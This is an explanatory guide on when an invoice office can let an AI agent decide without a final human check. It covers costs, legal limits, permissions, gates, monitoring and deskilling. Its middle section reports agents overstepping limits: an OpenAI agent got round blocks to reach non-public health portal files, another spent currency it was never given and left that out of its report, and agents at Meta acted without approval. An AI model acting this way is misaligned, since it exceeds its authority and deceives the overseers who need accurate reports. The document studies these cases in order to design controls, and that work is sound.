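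The rules on automated decisions protect individuals, so they don't stop an agent from approving or rejecting a company's invoice. A self-employed supplier is different, because a rejected invoice could cost them a month's income. Suppose 500 of the office's 10,000 invoices come from self-employed people and the agent proposes to reject 10% of those 500. A clerk could properly review all 50 rejections with little extra work, while the agent still handled the companies' invoices alone.

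An office that handles loans needs a way to reconsider refusals even where the agent may decide alone. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. US federal law doesn't generally require that a person make the decision to refuse a loan, but the lender must be able to give specific reasons, so an agent is unsuitable if the lender can't identify the real reasons for its decisions, even if they are accurate.

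The law leaves the least room for an agent in dismissals. In the EU, an employer would struggle to justify an automated dismissal as necessary for the employment contract, or to rely on consent, which employees are rarely free to refuse. For gig workers on digital platforms, a separate EU directive requires a person to make any decision to end the working relationship or close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The UK's new data-protection rules are looser, but an employer facing an unfair dismissal claim generally has to show that it investigated properly and heard the employee's side. A manager still has to find out why an employee was absent, even if an agent can assemble the attendance record.

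## When can the last human check be removed?

Where the law lets an agent decide alone, the office still has to judge whether to allow it. The answer will differ between types of invoice, because wrongly paying a regular supplier $200 does far less harm than paying a large sum to a fraudster. An office that makes one decision for all 10,000 invoices will probably keep some checks that cost more than they save and drop others that it needs.

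### One type of invoice at a time

Suppose 5,000 of the month's invoices are for less than $500 and come from suppliers the office has dealt with for years. People get 5% of these wrong and the agent 4%, the same rates as in the office as a whole. An error costs only $40 to put right, because the amounts are small and the suppliers cooperate. A clerk's decision costs $3, and the agent costs 20 cents an invoice to run.

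As before, a check costs $1.50. The clerks catch half of the agent's errors and object to 1% of its correct results, and a senior clerk settles each objection for $10. If the office removes the check, the senior clerk instead decides a random sample of 200 invoices each month, at a monthly cost of $2,000.

| Per month | People alone | Agent with checker | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of work, checks and samples | $15,000 | $9,980 | $3,000 |
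| Errors that remain | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Cost of those errors | $10,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected total | $25,000 | $13,980 | $11,000 |
| Payments at risk from one repeated mistake | $3,000 a day | $15,000 a day, for about a day | $15,000 a day, for about three days |
| Delay before a decision | Two days | One day | Minutes |
| Chance to reverse a payment | Until the next payment run | Until the next payment run | Only if payments wait |

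Removing the check doubles the number of errors, from 100 to 200. It is still cheaper, because the office saves $6,980 on checking and pays $4,000 for the extra errors. If an error cost more than about $70, keeping the check would be cheaper.

The worst plausible loss comes from a mistake that repeats. Suppose the largest supplier, which sends 30 of these invoices a day, changes its layout, and the agent starts paying wrong amounts of up to $500 each. The agent could then pay out up to $15,000 a day. If one clerk in five made the same mistake, it would affect only six invoices a day. A checker who sees all 30 would probably notice the mistake on the first day.

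Without a checker, the office depends on a sample of ten invoices a day. The supplier sends 12% of the invoices, so three days of samples have a 98% chance of including at least one of its invoices. If the senior clerk looks up a supplier's other invoices after finding any error, the office will probably discover the fault within those three days, but it may already have approved up to $45,000.

The office gains little from paying an invoice within minutes when it isn't due for 30 days. If the office holds approved payments for three working days before sending them, it can still cancel most of that $45,000. This delay replaces much of the protection the checker gave.

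An average can hide a loss the office couldn't absorb. *READY or Not* therefore allows a second limit alongside the reliability target, such as one on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The office could apply this limit to monthly losses. If errors cost $8,000 in 19 months out of 20 and $45,000 in the other, the average monthly loss is $9,850, but the average for the worst 5% of months is $45,000. If the office can't afford such a month, it needs a checker or tighter spending limits.

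By contrast, the human check on changes to a supplier's bank details should stay. Suppose a clerk phones suppliers to confirm 50 changes a month, at $10 a call. The calls cost $500 a month, so they pay for themselves if they stop one $4,000 fraud every eight months. A payment to a fraudster is also hard to recover.

### An accurate agent can exceed its authority

Accuracy figures measure whether an agent's decisions are right, but not whether it stayed within its permissions. A clerk who approved every invoice correctly but also read colleagues' salary files would pass any accuracy test.

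In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around blocks.

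The task was ordinary office research, and a test that scored only the final answer might have given the agent full marks. Detection was also slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent acted on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Agency staff read the email the next day, 12 weeks after the agent acted.

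The case shows that an agent can go beyond a harmless request without anyone intending it. We can't estimate from it how often a commercial product would do this, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

An agent may also leave such an action out of its report. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* describes another internal OpenAI model, which needed test currency to finish a coding job on 26 June. It spent some from a wallet that nobody had given it, then reported the job as done without mentioning the spending. The currency had no real value. OpenAI did not discover the incident until 25 September. An office therefore needs logs from its own payment and email systems as well as the agent's account of its work.

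Nobody has published a reliable rate for such behaviour. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that a database kept by METR held 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. An office can't turn that into a probability without knowing how many tasks agents completed in total. It can count attempts by its own agent, but even if the agent handles 10,000 invoices without an attempt, the true rate could still be three in 10,000. At 5,000 invoices a month, that would mean one or two attempts every month.

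### Permissions and spending limits

Permissions limit what an agent can do when it makes a wrong decision. In many finance departments, one person adds suppliers, another approves invoices and a third releases payments, so nobody can commit fraud alone. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payment systems can bring these separate controls under one identity. This can happen even when each permission looks reasonable on its own. The invoice agent needs to read invoices, orders and delivery notes and to record a decision, but it doesn't need to release payments or edit bank details.

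Permissions should also name the action and the amount. Mint describes a reviewer who was selling a keyboard and found that Meta's Muse agent had accepted a $600 offer and given the buyer his pickup address. He had chosen "Always" at the permission prompt but expected another prompt for each offer. The invoice office should let the agent approve invoices under $500 from a fixed list of suppliers, rather than give it general permission to "handle invoices".

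Even letting an agent post messages can cause trouble. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an in-house agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had consulted it. A colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to data they weren't authorised to see. Meta replied that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer should have checked. Both points are fair, but software that held the message until the first employee approved it would have given Meta another chance to stop the mistake.

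A spending limit caps the loss from mistakes that nobody predicted. Suppose the largest supplier's 30 daily invoices normally total $6,000. If the payment system pays no supplier more than $8,000 a day, the amount at risk from the layout change falls from $15,000 to $8,000 a day, and from $45,000 to $24,000 over three days. The payment system has to enforce this limit, because an agent might misread or ignore a written instruction. Each refused payment should alert a person.

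Limits don't stop ordinary errors. The agent's 200 small mistakes a month would all fall below them, so the office also needs accuracy gates.

### Gates for the invoice office

The table below sets out gates for the small invoices. The figures are reasonable choices for this example, not an industry standard, and other types need their own.

| Next stage | Evidence and threshold | Who decides | Go back a stage if |
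|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Clerks' error rate on 1,000 adjudicated invoices; the office's systems refuse every test payment and email from the agent | Office manager | Any action by the agent takes effect |
| Agent checks people | One month that includes a month-end; at least half of the agent's objections are right; no attempt to exceed its permissions | Office manager | Fewer than 40% of a month's objections are right |
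| People check the agent | 10,000 invoices that both sides decided separately; the whole 95% interval for the agent's error rate minus the clerks' lies below one point; the agent approves none of 100 forged or altered invoices | Finance director | The senior clerk finds 17 errors in a monthly sample of 200, or one payment to a wrong account |
| Selective automation | The same one-point test on at least 4,000 of those invoices, all above a confidence threshold frozen beforehand; a measured catch rate from 100 planted errors | Finance director | As above, or the agent exceeds its permissions |
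| Unattended operation | Five monthly samples of 200, with no more than 45 errors in total; lower expected cost than with the check; a worst loss the office can afford; a successful rehearsal of manual work | Finance director, with the risk manager's agreement | As above, or the office can no longer staff the samples |

The office has to collect the evidence for selective automation early, while clerks still decide the invoices independently. It can choose the confidence threshold during the month in shadow mode and test it over the next two months, when the agent checks the clerks' work and their first decisions serve as the human record.

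Evidence for the last gate is harder to get if clerks help the agent while it works. When a person only accepts or rejects a finished result, the saved records show what the agent would have done alone. But if a clerk answers its questions halfway through, the help changes what the agent does next, so *READY or Not* requires a fresh run or a simulation. The five monthly samples should therefore cover invoices that the agent decided without help, including those it handed to clerks after recording its own answer.

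An agent passes if it makes no more than 45 errors in 1,000. At that limit, the upper end of the 95% interval for its error rate is just below 6%, which is one point above the clerks' rate. An agent with a true error rate of 4% would pass about four times in five.

The finance director should decide the later steps, because the director answers for the losses and whoever runs the agent project has a reason to want the agent to pass. Returning an agent to an earlier stage should be much easier than advancing it. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that use AI, proposes slow promotion and immediate demotion. Any team member can demote an agent without formal approval, and one critical error is enough reason to do so. Promotion to the most independent of the four levels takes at least eight successful work cycles. Bara describes these numbers as estimates that still need testing, but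 it is sensible to make demotion easier than promotion, since an unnecessary week of checking harms the office much less than a month of undetected errors.

### The World Economic Forum's playbook

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini, centres on a written authorisation for each use of an agent. The same software would need one authorisation for small invoices and another for credit notes, which fits deciding separately for each type of document whether to remove the human check.

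The record has seven sections, covering the agent's purpose, its working context, its authority, the technical controls, the evidence, monitoring, and the approvals. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also lists the actions with serious consequences, along with whether the organisation can reverse each one, what checkpoint applies and who approves it. The organisation designs the system in the first phase, tests and releases it in the second, and monitors it in the third, with a gate at the end of each.

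The playbook covers authority and ownership more thoroughly than the invoice office's table does. One named person answers for the agent's results in the workflow, and another accepts the risk. The playbook also suggests capping what the agent may spend on computing, since an agent caught in a loop can run up a large bill. Where several agents work together, none can pass on authority it doesn't have.

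The playbook gives no numerical error thresholds and leaves each organisation to set its own standard. It mentions comparisons with human performance as one possible kind of evidence. An office could therefore complete all seven sections and still authorise an agent that gets 10% of invoices wrong. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews, and it reports no measured results from organisations that used the record. It is probably most useful as a form in which an office writes down its own thresholds.

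It also points out that the last check need not be done by a person. A fixed rule, such as a search for duplicate invoice numbers, is as reliable on the last invoice as on the first. Before paying a clerk to check 5,000 invoices, the office should see how many of the errors such rules would catch.

### Monitoring after the check has gone

After the last human check is removed, the monthly sample of 200 is the office's main evidence of the agent's accuracy. At a 4% error rate, the sample should contain eight errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A common rule in quality control sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here means 17 or more errors.

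| Agent's true error rate | Chance of an alarm at 17 errors, per month | Chance of an alarm at 14 errors, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 6% | 9% | 31% |
| 8% | 43% | 74% |
| 10% | 79% | 94% |

If the error rate rises by half, to 6%, the alarm at 17 will take more than ten months on average to go off. The rate has to roughly double for the alarm to go off quickly, and even then the chance is only 43% in the first month and 68% within two months.

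This is just about good enough for the small invoices. With errors at $40 each, restoring the full check would pay only if the agent's error rate reached about 8%. But the office can do better without spending more by setting the alarm at 14. A false alarm about once every 32 months is worth accepting for a 74% chance of noticing within a month that the error rate had doubled.

A larger sample would detect smaller changes, but it can soon cost more than it saves. Bara recommends that teams without past data start by sampling 20% of the work. For 5,000 invoices a month, sampling 1,000 would cost $10,000, while the full check costs $8,980, including the senior clerk's decisions on objections. A month or two of heavy sampling may still be worthwhile right after the check ends, when an unexpected fault is most likely.

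### When the model changes

The evidence applies to the version of the agent the office tested. *READY or Not* separates three kinds of change. If only costs or targets change, the office can recalculate from existing records. If the office changes its definition of a correct result, it can rescore the saved work, provided the records contain everything the new definition requires. If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, the office has to run the test again.

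The World Economic Forum similarly says that a person should review updates before they take effect, and that any change to an agent's practical mandate needs new authorisation.

When the supplier releases a new model, the office can run it in shadow mode beside the current one for a month. Suppose the two disagree on 150 of the 5,000 invoices, and the senior clerk decides which is right in each case, at a total cost of $1,500. If the current model is right on 80 and the new one on 70, the new model's error rate is 0.2 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The new model passes if the office allows an error rate up to one point higher, because the whole interval is below that limit.

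Small declines can add up over several versions, so the office also needs to compare the agent with people every so often, though by then people may no longer be doing the work.

### Loss of skill

Once the clerks stop deciding small invoices, the office gets no new human decisions on them, and its 5% error rate for people goes out of date. To prevent this, clerks can decide the 200 invoices sampled each month from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answers, before the senior clerk does. This costs $600 a month, so removing the check saves $2,380 a month instead of $2,980. After a year, the office will have 2,400 new human decisions, enough to estimate the clerks' error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points.

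The clerks also need the practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compares only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

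The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or avoid it. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. The result is a good reason to watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't show how much of the drop the AI caused.

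It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to invoices. Spotting a small growth on a moving image is a visual skill, while a clerk can follow written rules. But the doctors kept doing examinations, both with and without AI, whereas the clerks would give up nearly all their small invoices. Each of the five clerks would be left with 40 of the 200 sampled invoices a month, down from 1,000.

Nobody knows whether 40 is enough. Bara's framework requires regular periods of human-only work once an AI system produces work for people to review, but it cites older research on automation and has no new data on how much practice people need. The office can instead track the clerks' error rate in its own records. If the rate rose from 5% to 7%, six months of samples would contain about 84 errors instead of 60, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Clerks may take extra care with invoices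 they know the senior clerk will review, so the true decline in accuracy could be larger.

### Taking the work back

An office can move back a stage only if it has people to do the work. Deciding 5,000 invoices a month at three minutes each takes 250 hours, which is work for nearly two full-time clerks. Checking the agent's decisions would take about half as long, if the check's lower cost reflects the time it needs. An office that cut those jobs when it removed the check would have nobody to respond to an alarm.

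The clerks may also be less accurate than before when the work returns to them. If their error rate had risen to 7%, they would make 350 errors a month on the small invoices instead of 250, which would cost another $4,000. The World Economic Forum says an organisation must be able to pause an agent, withdraw its access and return to the earlier process without delay, and that staff should rehearse this under realistic conditions.

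The invoice office could rehearse by switching the agent off for one day each quarter and processing that day's 250 invoices by hand, which takes about 12.5 hours of work. This would show whether the clerks still have the right system permissions and know whom to phone about a missing delivery, which error rates don't measure.

If due dates let the office safely hold small invoices for ten working days, it has that long to find temporary staff while up to 2,500 invoices accumulate. Someone who still knows the job will have to train them, so the office should keep at least one such clerk even if the agent never fails.
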